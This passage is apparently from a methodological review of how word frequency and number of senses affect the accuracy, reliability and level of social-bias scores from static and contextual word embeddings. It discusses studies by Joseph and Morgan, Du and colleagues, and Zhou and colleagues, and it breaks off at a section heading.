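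Extra senses can make a word more frequent, but frequency can also increase the number of senses recorded for a word. Common words may acquire new senses because speakers readily extend them. Lexicographers also have more examples of common words to examine, so they may record rare senses that they would miss in an uncommon word. Part of the correlation between frequency and synset count would then come from how the dictionary was compiled and not from the language.

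The frequency of the whole word may not be the relevant frequency for a bias score. If "black" occurs 100,000 times and 30% of its uses are racial, the embedding is trained on 30,000 examples of the identity sense. "Dentist" would provide about the same number with only 30,000 occurrences, because nearly all of them are about the profession. A regression that includes log frequency treats "black" as the better-documented identity, although the two words have about equally many relevant examples and the embedding of "black" also mixes in 70,000 uses of its other senses.

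## Do frequency and sense counts explain where embeddings disagree with surveys?

If rarity or extra senses make a word's vector a poor guide to how people see a group, embeddings should disagree with surveys more often for words like "principal" than for words like "dentist". In the most direct test of this on identity words, Joseph and Morgan used frequency, synset count and two properties of the survey answers to predict where embeddings and respondents agree. Neither frequency nor synset count predicted agreement consistently across four surveys. This result concerns how accurate bias scores are, and either variable could still have a large effect on how high or low the scores are.

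### Four surveys and twelve embeddings

Most of Joseph and Morgan's 57 identities came in groups of six, such as a medical group that included "doctor", "nurse" and "patient". Three others ("principal", "scientist" and "coach") were random additions. Joseph and Morgan left "police officer" out of the analysis because some embeddings have no vectors for two-word phrases. They recruited 247 US respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent rated four identities, and about 15 people rated each identity.

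The respondents used sliders to place an identity on 17 dimensions:

- how good, how powerful and how active such people are;
- their typical age and gender;
- what percentage of them are White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern;
- how strongly the word brings to mind family, politics, justice, medicine, business, education and religion.

Pilot respondents found some questions confusing, such as what share of white people are white. So Joseph and Morgan didn't ask about gender for six words, including "girl", or about race for five, including "Arab".

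They also used three surveys by other researchers. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected gender ratings for 287 occupations, and Agarwal and colleagues collected ratings of 195 nationalities and occupations on five personality traits. Smith-Lovin and Robinson measured how good, powerful and active people consider 654 identities.

Joseph and Morgan computed bias scores using twelve ready-made static embeddings, eight of them versions of GloVe, with several sets of seed words and seven scoring formulas, including RIPA. Across all combinations and surveys, the average correlation between bias scores and mean survey answers was 0.32.

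Agreement between embeddings and surveys depended more on the dimension than on the method. Scores tracked beliefs about gender and medicine much better than beliefs about race. The main reason seems to be that respondents saw larger differences between identities on some dimensions than on others. They thought some identities were almost entirely male and others almost entirely female, but their estimates of the percentage of Asians varied little across identities. A dimension's variance across identities had a correlation of 0.91 with how well embeddings captured it. Joseph and Morgan point out that embeddings might capture race better than gender for a list of heavily racialized and ungendered identities.

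### The age of a boy

A correlation describes a whole dimension, so it can't show which identities an embedding gets wrong. For that, Joseph and Morgan scored each belief separately, where a belief is one identity on one dimension. Their example is the age of a boy:

1. Find the identities that respondents clearly consider younger or older than a boy. An identity counts as younger if its mean age plus one standard error is below the boy's mean age minus one standard error, and as older if the reverse holds. Call the number of such identities N.
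2. Score "boy" and these identities for age in the embedding.
3. Count the identities that the embedding places on the same side of "boy" as the respondents do. Call this number N_c.
4. The accuracy for this belief is N_c/N.

Suppose respondents put boys at 10 years old on average, toddlers at 3 and minors at 9.5, each with a standard error of one year. Toddlers count because 3 + 1 is less than 10 − 1, but minors don't because 9.5 + 1 is more than 10 − 1. If 40 identities pass this check and the embedding puts 34 of them on the correct side of "boy", its accuracy is 85%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

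The check is fairly loose because it requires the means of two identities with equal standard errors to differ by only two standard errors. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time even if the whole population saw no difference between the two groups. With 15 respondents per identity, some of the embedding's apparent errors are therefore due to sampling error in the survey.

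On average, the embeddings ranked 74.9% of comparisons correctly in the new survey, 82.1% in data from Bolukbasi and colleagues, 72.0% in data from Smith-Lovin and Robinson, and 71.4% in data from Agarwal and colleagues. A correlation of 0.32 would put only about 60% of pairs in the right order if both variables were normally distributed. Dropping the close comparisons accounts for part of the difference. The rest arises because Joseph and Morgan kept only the combination of embedding, seed words and formula with the highest correlation for each dimension.

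Joseph and Morgan chose that combination using the same survey answers they then tried to predict. Twelve embeddings and seven formulas give 84 combinations for each set of seed words. If the scores and survey answers were unrelated, the best of 84 independent correlations across 56 identities would be about 0.33 on average. The 84 combinations overlap heavily, so luck adds less than this, but the percentages are still somewhat too high. Choosing the best combination also tends to discard the embeddings in which frequency or ambiguity most reduces accuracy on a given dimension, so the two variables were tested under conditions that favour accurate scores.

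### A regression with curves

To explain why accuracy varied between beliefs, Joseph and Morgan used a generalized additive model (GAM). An ordinary regression gives each predictor a single slope, so a tenfold increase in frequency must have the same effect among rare words as among common ones. Baayen and Linke, in *An introduction to the generalized additive model*, present GAMs as a way to study relations that don't follow a straight line, including those where the outcome is a number of successes out of a number of trials. With the usual choice of scale for such outcomes, the model is

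log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + f₁(distance) + f₂(disagreement) + f₃(log frequency) + f₄(synset count),

where p is the probability that the embedding ranks a comparison correctly. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 for p = 50% and 1.39 for p = 80%. The four predictors are:

- *distance*, the gap between the mean belief about the identity and the median of all identities on that dimension;
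- *disagreement*, the standard deviation of the respondents' answers;
- *log frequency*, from wordfreq, a published list of word frequencies;
- *synset count*, from WordNet.

Each f is a smooth term, a curve whose shape the program estimates from the data. The program adds up a few simple curves and penalizes bending, so the result bends only where this improves the fit by more than the penalty. The effective degrees of freedom measure how much the fitted curve can bend. A value of 1 means a straight line, and higher values allow more turns. The highest value Joseph and Morgan report is 4, which suggests that they capped every curve there.

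Joseph and Morgan plotted accuracy against signed distance from the median, negative on one side and positive on the other. Accuracy was almost perfect at both extremes and lower in the middle, so fitting this U shape requires a curve rather than a straight line.

Deviance explained corresponds to the share of variance explained in ordinary regression. Deviance measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the observed results. Suppose two beliefs have 40 comparisons each, and the embedding gets 36 right for one and 24 for the other. A model without predictors assigns both a probability of 75% and has a deviance of 10.1. If a model with predictors assigns them probabilities of 85% and 65%, its deviance is 1.3, so it explains 1 − 1.3/10.1, or 87%, of the deviance.

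### What the curves show

The table gives each curve's effective degrees of freedom, then the deviance that all the predictors explain together. Bolukbasi and colleagues could supply only the mean rating for each occupation, so that model has no term for disagreement.

| Survey | Distance | Disagreement | Log frequency | Synset count | Deviance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and Morgan | 3.96 | 3.66 | 3.93 | 1.00 | 31.8% |
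| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 3.59 | – | 3.89 | 3.93 | 34.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 3.96 | 3.68 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 16.9% |
| Smith-Lovin and Robinson | 4.00 | 3.97 | 3.95 | 3.98 | 21.6% |

The frequency curve is close to maximum complexity in all four surveys, and so is the synset curve in three of them. In the new survey, the synset term is a straight line. The size of an effect depends on how far the curve rises and falls, not on its complexity, since a curve can turn several times and stay near zero. For the Smith-Lovin and Robinson data, the vertical axis is labelled from −0.6 to 0.6 in log-odds. Across that whole range, accuracy for an otherwise average identity would go from about 59% to 82%, so frequency and synset count could have had at most a moderate effect there. The axis for the new survey runs from 0 to 6, so effects there could be much larger.

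According to Joseph and Morgan, distance from the median was the only consistent predictor across the four surveys, with an exception at the extremes of the Smith-Lovin and Robinson data. They attribute that exception to a few outliers on the scale from bad to good. Disagreement wasn't a consistent predictor, although they say in their introduction that embeddings are more accurate for beliefs people agree on. They support that claim partly by arguing that beliefs at the ends of a scale must have low variance.

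The inconsistent results count against a strong general effect of ambiguity on accuracy. If extra senses regularly made scores less accurate, accuracy should fall as the synset count rises for occupations, nationalities and family roles alike. If rare words had unreliable vectors, accuracy should rise with frequency.

But the synset result for the new survey is hard to use. In the other three surveys, the horizontal axis for synset count runs from 0 to 1.2 or 1.4, which would fit a base-10 logarithm, with 0 for one sense and 1.4 for about 25. The new survey includes "thug", which has only one sense in WordNet 3.0 and so should be at 0, but the axis for that survey is labelled from 0.6 to 1.4. Either Joseph and Morgan defined the variable differently for that survey or there was an error in preparing it, and the paper doesn't mention any transformation. Until someone checks, the straight line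 is weak evidence for or against an effect of sense count.

Distance predicts ranking accuracy partly because large gaps are easier to rank, and an identity at the end of a scale is far from most of the others. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 for every pair. The identity at the top of the scale would be ranked correctly in 88% of comparisons and the one in the middle in 77%, even though the embedding measures both equally well. Distance therefore doesn't explain why an embedding represents some identities badly.

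The four predictors do not explain some of the clearest cases. On the percentage of a group who are Black, the embedding ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly but did poorly on "liberal", although Joseph and Morgan describe the three words as similar on the other explanatory factors. They call the reason an open question.

### Accuracy can stay the same while scores shift

The model's outcome is accuracy, so it tests frequency and synset count only as moderators. Either one could confound the level of the scores without this showing in the model's results.

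In this example, four invented identities are scored for gender, and a positive score means a female lean. Survey beliefs match the scores that the texts alone would produce, but frequency lowers the score of every frequent word by 0.03, a shift toward male like the one Valentini and colleagues found in shuffled text.

| Identity | Frequency | Score from texts alone | Measured score | Comparisons ranked correctly |
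|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | −0.04 | −0.07 | 3 of 3 |
| B | High | +0.01 | −0.02 | 2 of 3 |
| C | Low | −0.01 | −0.01 | 2 of 3 |
| D | Low | +0.04 | +0.04 | 3 of 3 |

The artefact makes B look more male than C, although respondents consider B more female. This error lowers the accuracy of both B and C, because each appears in the other's comparisons. Frequent and rare identities therefore have the same accuracy, 83%, and a regression of accuracy on frequency shows no relationship. Yet the artefact shifted the scores of both frequent words by more than the true difference between B and C, and it changed B's lean from female to male.

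The effect of extra senses also depends on the dimension. The verb "judge" still has much to do with courts and contests, so it may leave the word's association with justice intact while blurring its associations with age or gender. The musical sense of "minor" could pull the word away from childhood but probably has little to do with medicine. Joseph and Morgan's model uses a single synset curve for all 17 dimensions, so if extra senses help on some dimensions and hurt on others, the curve averages those effects. The model also has no term for dimension, although dimension was the strongest influence on the correlations.

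A regression that tested the level directly would use the bias score as its outcome:

bias score = b₀ + b₁ × survey belief + b₂ × log frequency + b₃ × synset count.

In the invented example, b₂ would be negative and pick up the artefact that the accuracy model misses.

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) does something close to this for general vocabulary. It predicts the cosine between two words from human ratings of their similarity, then compares the remaining error with frequency. Cosines tended to be too low for frequent words (the correlation was −0.18). In a regression that also included the number of senses, a word twice as frequent had a cosine about 0.011 lower. The test didn't single out identity words, and an error in a single cosine may not carry over to a bias score. But the test does record whether cosines are too high or too low, which Joseph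 and Morgan's accuracy measure does not.

### Which words are in the test?

Joseph and Morgan wanted identities that people would recognize, and their selection rules removed many of the words for which frequency and ambiguity should matter most. They excluded words whose dominant sense is a verb, such as "suspect" and "accused", and words that WordNet doesn't list as a noun or an adjective. They kept only words that were common on Wikipedia or occurred more than 2,500 times in a collection of 56 million tweets.

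The new survey's frequency axis is labelled from −13 to −8. If these are natural logarithms of a word's share of all text, the identities range from about 2 to about 335 occurrences per million words. In the shuffled Wikipedia, the male lean became large at around 10,000 occurrences in 1.7 billion words, or 6 per million. Many of the identities are probably above that point, and first names rare enough to have poorly trained vectors are absent. Frequency therefore hardly varies in the range that matters most, so it can't show much of an effect.

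The same rules did less to limit ambiguity because they target verbs. Words with several noun and adjective senses remained, including "black", "white", "minor", "patient" and "principal". The missing information for these words is what share of their uses in text refers to people.

The other surveys partly check both points, because they have separate word lists. On the same reading of the axis, the 654 identities from Smith-Lovin and Robinson start at about 0.1 occurrences per million, so their frequency range is about 20 times as wide as the new survey's. Frequency still wasn't a consistent predictor. The narrow selection may have hidden an effect in the new survey, but it can't be the only reason the surveys show no common pattern.

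The frequencies also come from a general list, wordfreq, whereas the embeddings were trained on tweets, news, Wikipedia and the wider web. "Senator" is presumably more common in news than in tweets, and "jerk" more common in tweets. Only a word's count in the training text can have affected its vector, and wordfreq only approximates that count. Random errors of this kind usually make a relation look weaker than it is. The best embedding differed between dimensions, so the size of the error for a given word also differed between dimensions.

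Testing different words can change the conclusion even when the embedding stays the same. Joseph and Morgan tested an embedding from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to remove gender bias. Its gender scores correlated with people's beliefs at 0.05 for the occupations from the earlier survey, but at 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's own list.

### Few words, many comparisons

The models use far fewer independent observations than their size suggests. Excluding the questions they left out, Joseph and Morgan's survey yields about 920 beliefs. Distance and disagreement can differ for each belief, but frequency and synset count are properties of the word, so each has at most 56 different values, repeated across up to 17 dimensions. If "coach" has an unusual vector for reasons unrelated to its frequency, the model may include up to 17 beliefs with unusual accuracy, all at that one frequency.

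Du and colleagues chose multilevel regression for their own study of bias scores because it accounts for such groupings. It allows observations from the same group to share part of their error, whereas an ordinary regression or a basic GAM treats every observation as independent.

The occupation survey avoids this repetition because it has only one dimension, so each word contributes one belief. But all four surveys share another problem, which is that the GAM weights each belief by its number of comparisons, as if each comparison were a separate trial. With 287 occupations, there are up to 287 × 286 = 82,082 trials. These include every pair twice, once from each side, and all derive from the same 287 vectors.

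When a program counts tens of thousands of trials, even small bends in a curve can improve the fit enough to outweigh their penalty. That may be why nearly every curve in the table is close to the maximum of 4. The bends could reflect the peculiarities of a few words rather than a general effect of frequency or ambiguity. Researchers could check this by randomly reassigning the frequencies among the identities, keeping each identity's beliefs together, and refitting the model many times. If random frequencies produced equally tall curves and explained as much deviance, the original curve would not be evidence of an effect.

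The four predictors together explain 31.8% of the deviance for the new survey, but distance could account for most of that. Refitting the model without frequency and synset count would show how much those two add, but Joseph and Morgan don't report this comparison.

### Later studies

No later study appears to have regressed the bias scores of identity words on frequency and number of senses to estimate their effects. The materials for such a study are public. In *embedding impressions*, Joseph and Morgan provide every respondent's answer for each identity and dimension, and the code that computes the embedding scores.

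Later studies only partly address this question. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022), the preprint of van Loon and colleagues' study of tweets, relates bias scores to name frequency but not to number of senses. Guilbeault and Desikan controlled for both frequency and number of senses in their study of abstract and concrete words, but they studied general vocabulary. In one check, they removed nouns that denote people, the words at issue here. Abstract words still leaned male, so identity words aren't the source of that lean.

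Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, come closest to testing this. They used embeddings trained on English books from each decade between 1900 and 2000 to score 58 stigmatized groups, including immigrants, smokers and people who are blind. For each group and decade, they found the ten traits, out of 414, whose vectors were closest to the group's labels, and averaged how pleasant those traits are. The average score across groups hardly changed over the century. For the groups with suitable data, they then controlled for three variables: how frequent the labels were, how many meanings they had unrelated to the group, and how far their meaning had drifted. The average trend remained flat, and none of the three variables significantly altered the rate of change.

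This is good evidence that label frequency and ambiguity don't create the flat trend, but much weaker evidence that they don't affect the level of the scores. A rare label could make a group look more negative by the same amount in every decade without changing the trend.

A stable average can also hide large errors for single groups. Among the 58 groups, HIV has the steepest fall, and its closest traits in 1900 included "spiritual", "ethical" and "artistic". The virus got its name in the 1980s, so the score for 1900 can't reflect attitudes to people who have it. Whatever the labels meant then, the fall comes from a change in what they refer to or how often they occur, not from growing stigma.

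Controls for the group labels do not cover the traits either. In 2000, "spiteful" and "suave" were both among the ten closest traits for blind people, short people, labourers and people with piercings. These groups share no obvious stereotype. Both words are uncommon, and embeddings can place words near each other partly because of their frequency, so the traits' rarity may partly explain why they appear for all four groups.

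## Do frequency and sense counts explain how consistent bias scores are?

In the two main regressions on this question, frequency and number of senses explain little of why some words get more consistent vectors or bias scores than others. But both include other predictors that partly measure frequency. Frequency seems to matter more when the training text changes than when a program retrains on the same text.

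### Do a word's neighbours stay the same?

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured how consistent word vectors are, rather than bias scores. They listed a word's ten nearest neighbours in two embeddings and counted how many appeared in both lists. When they trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only the random start, "international" had an average of four neighbours in common between runs, a stability of 40%.

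They then predicted the stability of 2,521 words across 105 kinds of embedding, which combined seven sets of texts (five sections of the newspaper, all five combined, and proceedings of the European Parliament), three training methods and five vector sizes from 50 to 800 entries. The regression has 27,794,025 observations, which is exactly 2,521 × 105 × 105, so each word seems to appear once for every ordered pair of kinds. If so, fewer than 1% of the observations compare two embeddings of the same kind, and the outcome mostly reflects differences between corpora, methods and vector sizes rather than between repeated training runs.

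Wendlandt and colleagues used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to an ordinary linear regression. The penalty stops closely related predictors from getting huge weights that cancel out. The full model had an R² of 0.301, so it explained about 30% of the variance in stability. They refitted it with different sets of predictors:

| Predictors in the model | R² with raw frequency | R² with normalized frequency |
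|---|---|---|
| All | 0.301 | 0.303 |
| All except frequency | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Frequency only | 0.008 | 0.0059 |

They concluded that frequency "is not a major factor in stability". However, the model is linear in raw frequency rather than log frequency, so it treats an increase from 10 to 110 occurrences the same as one from 100,000 to 100,100. It would therefore largely miss an effect confined to rarer words.

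How far into the corpus a word first appears is another predictor that overlaps with frequency. If a word's ten occurrences are scattered at random, the first comes on average 1/11, or 9%, of the way through. With 1,000 occurrences, it comes about 0.1% of the way through. This predictor has the two largest weights in the model, −1.52 and −1.49. Wendlandt and colleagues take them as evidence that the order of the training text matters, but order can't affect two of their three methods, so the predictor may partly stand in for frequency. Removing this predictor but keeping frequency lowered R² only to 0.291, and they don't report removing both.

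*Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) also says that most of the factors in such studies are related to frequency. Part of speech, for example, is related because some parts of speech are more common than others.

### A missing weight for word senses

Wendlandt and colleagues list the 28 predictors with weights above 0.1 in absolute value, and the number of WordNet senses isn't among them. This doesn't show that senses are unimportant, because the weights are unstandardized. Each weight gives the change in the outcome for one unit of its predictor, and the units differ. For example, the predictor for whether a word is a numeral can only be 0 or 1, while a word can have dozens of senses.

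If the weight for senses were −0.05, it would be too small for the list, but the model's predictions for a word with 21 senses and a word with one sense would still differ by 20 × 0.05 = 1.0, almost as much as the weight for numerals (1.12). Wendlandt and colleagues warn that the weights are difficult to interpret for this reason. Removing the sense count and refitting the model would have been more informative, but they report that test only for frequency and position in the corpus.

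Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018), in *Predicting Word Embeddings Variability*, give a clearer answer about senses. They trained SGNS five times on each of three corpora of about 100 million words, changing only the random elements of training. On average, 16% to 18% of a word's 25 nearest neighbours differed between two runs. Neighbours varied slightly more for words with more definitions in Wiktionary. They also varied more for very rare and very frequent words than for those in between, and more for proper nouns than for other words, which is a concern for bias tests that use first names. The full model for predicting this variation explained 39% to 48% of the variance, and the closeness of a word's nearest neighbour contributed most.

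### How reliable is a gender bias score?

A word's neighbours can change without much effect on its bias score, so Du and colleagues studied the scores directly. They trained SGNS and GloVe 32 times each on three corpora, drawn from Wikipedia and the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians. They scored words against 23 pairs of gendered seed words, such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt", using three formulas: the difference in cosines, RIPA, and a count of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female.

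*Test-retest reliability* is the agreement between repeated measurements of the same thing. For each target word, Du and colleagues compared its scores with the 23 gender pairs across the 32 training runs, using an intraclass correlation. In simplified form, this is

reliability = variance between pairs / (variance between pairs + variance from training).

If a word's scores have a variance of 0.0016 between gender pairs and 0.0004 from training, its reliability is 0.0016/0.0020 = 0.8. If the variance between pairs is only 0.0004, its reliability is 0.5, even though the variance from training is the same. Low reliability can therefore mean either that the scores change a lot between runs or that they hardly differ between gender pairs.

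Most words had a reliability above 0.6. In SGNS embeddings of Wikipedia, reliability was below 0.5 for 0.1% of the full vocabulary and 0.01% of a list of 10,000 common words. So rare words are more likely to have unreliable scores, but very few do.

Du and colleagues measured agreement between the three formulas by averaging each word's scores over the 32 runs and comparing the formulas instead of the runs. Agreement was low for most words, even though the formulas' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words. This can happen if the formulas rank words in a similar order but disagree about which gender pairs make a particular word look most male.

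### The multilevel regression

Reliability scores from the same algorithm or corpus aren't independent, and ignoring this would make the standard errors too small. Du and colleagues' multilevel model is

reliability = b₀ + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × log senses + … + algorithm offset + corpus offset + error.

Each offset raises or lowers the reliability of every word from one algorithm or corpus by the same amount. The model estimates how much the offsets vary, which shows how much of the variance in reliability is due to the algorithm, the corpus and the properties of words. It has no offset for individual words, although the same word can appear under both algorithms and all three corpora.

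The table gives the main estimates. The R² change is how much explained variance the model loses without that predictor.

| Predictor | Test-retest estimate | R² change | Agreement estimate | R² change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log frequency | 0.0062 | 0.0275 | 0.0241 | 0 |
| Log number of senses | −0.0012 | 0.0002 | −0.0007 | 0 |
| Vector length | −0.0118 | 0.0456 | −0.0051 | 0 |
| Embedding stability | 0.0457 | 0.1020 | 0.0186 | 0 |

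Embedding stability is how similar a word's vectors are across training runs, after rotating the embeddings to line them up.

Du and colleagues call the estimates standardized, but the outcome can't have been. In an ordinary regression with every variable standardized, a coefficient of 0.0062 could by itself account for at most 0.0062², or 0.004%, of the variance, far less than 2.75%. The estimates make more sense if only the predictors are standardized. Reliability would then rise from, say, 0.900 to 0.906 with a one standard deviation increase in log frequency, and fall from 0.900 to 0.899 with the same increase in log senses. Both effects are tiny, and the sense count adds almost nothing to the model.

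The training algorithm explains 18% of the variance in test-retest reliability and 43% of the variance in agreement between formulas. Properties of words explain only about 6% of the variance in agreement between formulas. The algorithm is therefore a better guide to whether a word's score depends on the formula than the word's frequency or ambiguity. But both percentages for the algorithm come from comparing only SGNS and GloVe, and they could change a great deal if other algorithms were added.

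### Frequency may also act through other predictors

The coefficient on log frequency measures how reliability differs between frequent and rare words whose vectors are equally long and stable. If frequency affects reliability by changing a vector's length or stability, the other predictors' coefficients include that part of its effect.

Suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in log frequency increased embedding stability by half a standard deviation. This would add 0.5 × 0.0457 = 0.023 to reliability. With the direct effect of 0.0062, the total would be 0.029, nearly five times the published coefficient. The coefficient on senses could be too small for the same reason if ambiguous words have less stable vectors, as Pierrejean and Tanguy's result suggests.

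The R² changes for test-retest reliability also suggest that the predictors overlap. All the word properties and the choice of formula together explain 32.6% of the variance, but their separate R² changes add up to 20.6%. The remaining 12 or so percentage points can't be attributed to any one predictor, and some of that may be due to frequency. A model without vector length and embedding stability would give a better estimate of frequency's total effect, but Du and colleagues don't report one.

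Frequency's effect through vector length is harder to predict. In skip-gram, vector length rises with frequency among rare words but falls among common ones. Du and colleagues found that words with longer vectors had less reliable scores, whereas Pierrejean and Tanguy found that such words kept more of their neighbours. The two studies measured different outcomes, and only Du and colleagues controlled for embedding stability, which could reverse the direction of the association.

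### Retraining on the same text and on new text

*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) distinguishes consistency across random seeds from consistency across comparable corpora. In *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) tested both on Wikipedias in seven languages and found that frequency affects the two kinds of consistency differently.

Rettenmeier argues that neighbour overlap is a poor measure of stability. Between two runs of word2vec, "angular" fell from ninth to eleventh place among the neighbours of "momentum", and so out of the top ten, although its cosine similarity only changed from 0.576 to 0.570. Overlap depends on how widely spaced a word's neighbours are as well as on how much the cosines change. Rettenmeier predicted whether words would keep their nearest neighbour, assuming equal noise for all pairs of words, and the predictions correlated with the measured overlap at 0.968 or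 more. Researchers still use overlap as a check. For example, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) compares each word's 20 nearest neighbours across five runs before measuring bias in historical texts.

Rettenmeier instead measured how much a word's cosines with other words change between runs, which is more relevant to bias scores because they are differences between cosines. When the runs used the same articles in a different order, instability hardly depended on frequency. The relation was not significant in GloVe or FastText, and in word2vec instability changed by less than 20% across the frequency range.

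Rettenmeier imitated new text by drawing articles at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. In English word2vec embeddings, this changed cosines almost twice as much on average as reordering the articles did. The additional instability was smaller for more frequent words in word2vec and GloVe. It did not vary with frequency in FastText, perhaps because FastText builds a rare word's vector from fragments the word shares with other words.

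In Du and colleagues' study, all 32 runs for each corpus and algorithm used the same text, which may help explain the small frequency coefficient. A rare name could get nearly the same score in every run but a very different one from another sample of articles.

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) also links rarity to uncertainty. It treats each GloVe vector as the coefficients of a regression that predicts a word's co-occurrence counts, then uses the prediction errors to estimate the variance of the word's position without retraining. In a corpus of twentieth-century American English, this variance fell smoothly as frequency rose.

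Vallebueno and colleagues also found that the level of a bias score varied with frequency. Relative to white surnames, Asian surnames were more strongly associated with words such as "devious" and "bizarre" when the Asian surnames were frequent. They suggest that this is because the most frequent surnames, such as "Mao", tend to belong to historical figures. If so, the higher scores would reflect whom the names refer to rather than noisy vectors.

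Frequency is still a poor guide to how stable a particular word is. When Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, divided the vocabulary into five frequency groups, the median overlap of neighbours rose with frequency, but overlap varied widely within every group. According to their summary of earlier work, Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, found words of medium frequency the least reliable, while Pierrejean and Tanguy found them the most stable.

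### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Borah and colleagues also ran WEAT on three embeddings from each training method, all trained on the same sample of Wikipedia. The table shows the lowest and highest effect sizes for three of their eight tests.

| Comparison | FastText | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American and African American names, pleasant or unpleasant | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.39 to 0.40 | 0.59 to 0.64 |
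| Names of young and old people, pleasant or unpleasant | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.87 to 1.16 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| Mental and physical disease, temporary or permanent | −0.94 to −0.93 | 1.34 to 1.43 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

FastText gave the most consistent results, but for diseases its effect size had the opposite sign to those of the other two methods. Because the text was the same, the three results can't all be right about how it describes mental illness. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) found that changing the number of dimensions in the vectors also altered WEAT scores noticeably, but in no consistent direction.

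Frequency can distort scores in a way that even makes them look more reliable. Du and colleagues' gender pairs include "his" and "hers", which differ in frequency far more than "he" and "she" do. If this imbalance shifts a word's score for "his" and "hers" by the same amount in every run, it can increase the variance between pairs without adding noise from training. Suppose it adds 0.0012 to that variance for the word with a reliability of 0.5 in the earlier example. Its reliability rises to 0.8, although its scores have become less accurate.

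## Do frequency and sense effects persist in contextual models?

Contextual embeddings should solve much of the sense problem, because a researcher can collect sentences in which "minor" means a child and leave out the ones about music. But in BERT, cosine similarity still depends on how common a word is, even between two uses with the same meaning. Nobody seems to have measured how much this frequency effect changes the bias scores of identity words.

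### A new vector for every sentence

The standard version of BERT processes a sentence in 12 steps, called layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every word from the vectors of the whole sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vectors vary across sentences, using the average cosine between them, called *self-similarity*. In a static embedding, self-similarity is always 1. In BERT, GPT-2 and the earlier model ELMo, it was lower in the higher layers. After an adjustment for the similarity that all words share, a single direction accounted on average for less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, so one static vector would be a poor replacement for them.

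Contextual models can represent a word's senses with different vectors, but researchers lose part of this advantage when they average the word's vectors over sentences that mix its senses, as many bias tests do. Frequency could also matter, because these models start from a table with one vector per token, and training gives common tokens more updates and more varied contexts. Ethayarajh found that words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they aren't ambiguous in the usual way, and concluded that variety of contexts matters more than number of senses. But these words are also among the most frequent in English, so the comparison can't separate variety from frequency.

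### Lower cosines for frequent words

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, by Kaitlyn Zhou, Ethayarajh, Card and Jurafsky, examined frequency and number of senses together. The Stanford team used 5,423 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset in which both sentences in a pair contain the same word and a label records whether it has the same meaning in each. For example, "avoid" has the same meaning in avoiding gamblers and avoiding a ball, but "carry" has different meanings in carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water. For each pair, the team computed the cosine between the word's two BERT vectors. They estimated word frequency from Wikipedia and a collection of books, which together approximate BERT's training text.

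They ran separate regressions for pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings, so that human judgements of meaning couldn't account for the result. The table gives the change in cosine for each predictor.

| Predictor | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Log frequency, no controls | −0.011 | −0.014 |
| Log frequency, all controls | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Log number of WordNet senses | −0.002 (not significant) | −0.009 |
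| Same word form in both sentences | 0.056 | 0.047 |
| Noun rather than verb | 0.008 | −0.006 (not significant) |

The logarithms are base 2, so each frequency coefficient is the change in predicted cosine when a word's frequency doubles. A word about a thousand times as common as another (ten doublings) has a predicted cosine 0.10 lower in the first group and 0.13 lower in the second. The controls hardly change these figures. WiC uses each word in about four pairs on average, which makes the published standard errors too small. However, the frequency coefficients are about 15 standard errors from zero and would still be significant after a large correction.

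The number of senses is a weaker predictor. When a word has the same meaning in both sentences, its other dictionary senses have no clear effect on the cosine after controlling for frequency, word form and part of speech.

The team also classified the pairs by cosine, counting a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine passed 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training data. In the most frequent tenth of the pairs, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% passed the cutoff. A single cutoff therefore makes common words seem more ambiguous than people judge them to be.

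Bias scores compare different words, so the team's second dataset, SCWS, is more relevant. It has human ratings, from 1 to 10, of how similar two words are in the sentences where they appear. Across 1,406 pairs of different words, doubling the frequency of both words lowered the cosine by 0.008, with human ratings and number of senses held constant. The number of senses had no detectable effect (p = 0.61). In 214 pairs that repeated the same word, both frequency and number of senses lowered the cosine.

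If this regression applied exactly to a bias score, the target word's frequency would cancel, because it would lower the cosines with "he" and "she" by the same amount. Only the frequencies of the seeds, "he" and "she", would affect the score. With their Wikipedia counts, the cosines with "he" would be about 0.007 too low, and every target word would lean slightly female. But the regression is linear and has no interaction between the two words' frequencies, so it can't rule out a distortion like the one in GloVe, which moved frequent and rare targets in opposite directions.

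Adding frequency as a linear correction also did little to improve predictions of the human ratings. Cosine alone explained 40.4% of their variance. The Stanford team's model with cosine, number of senses and an indicator for repeated words explained 44.3%, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6%. The team concluded that a linear correction can't solve the problem. But a bias score is a small difference between two cosines, so a correction that barely improves predictions of similarity ratings could still matter for the score.

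### The space a word's vectors occupy

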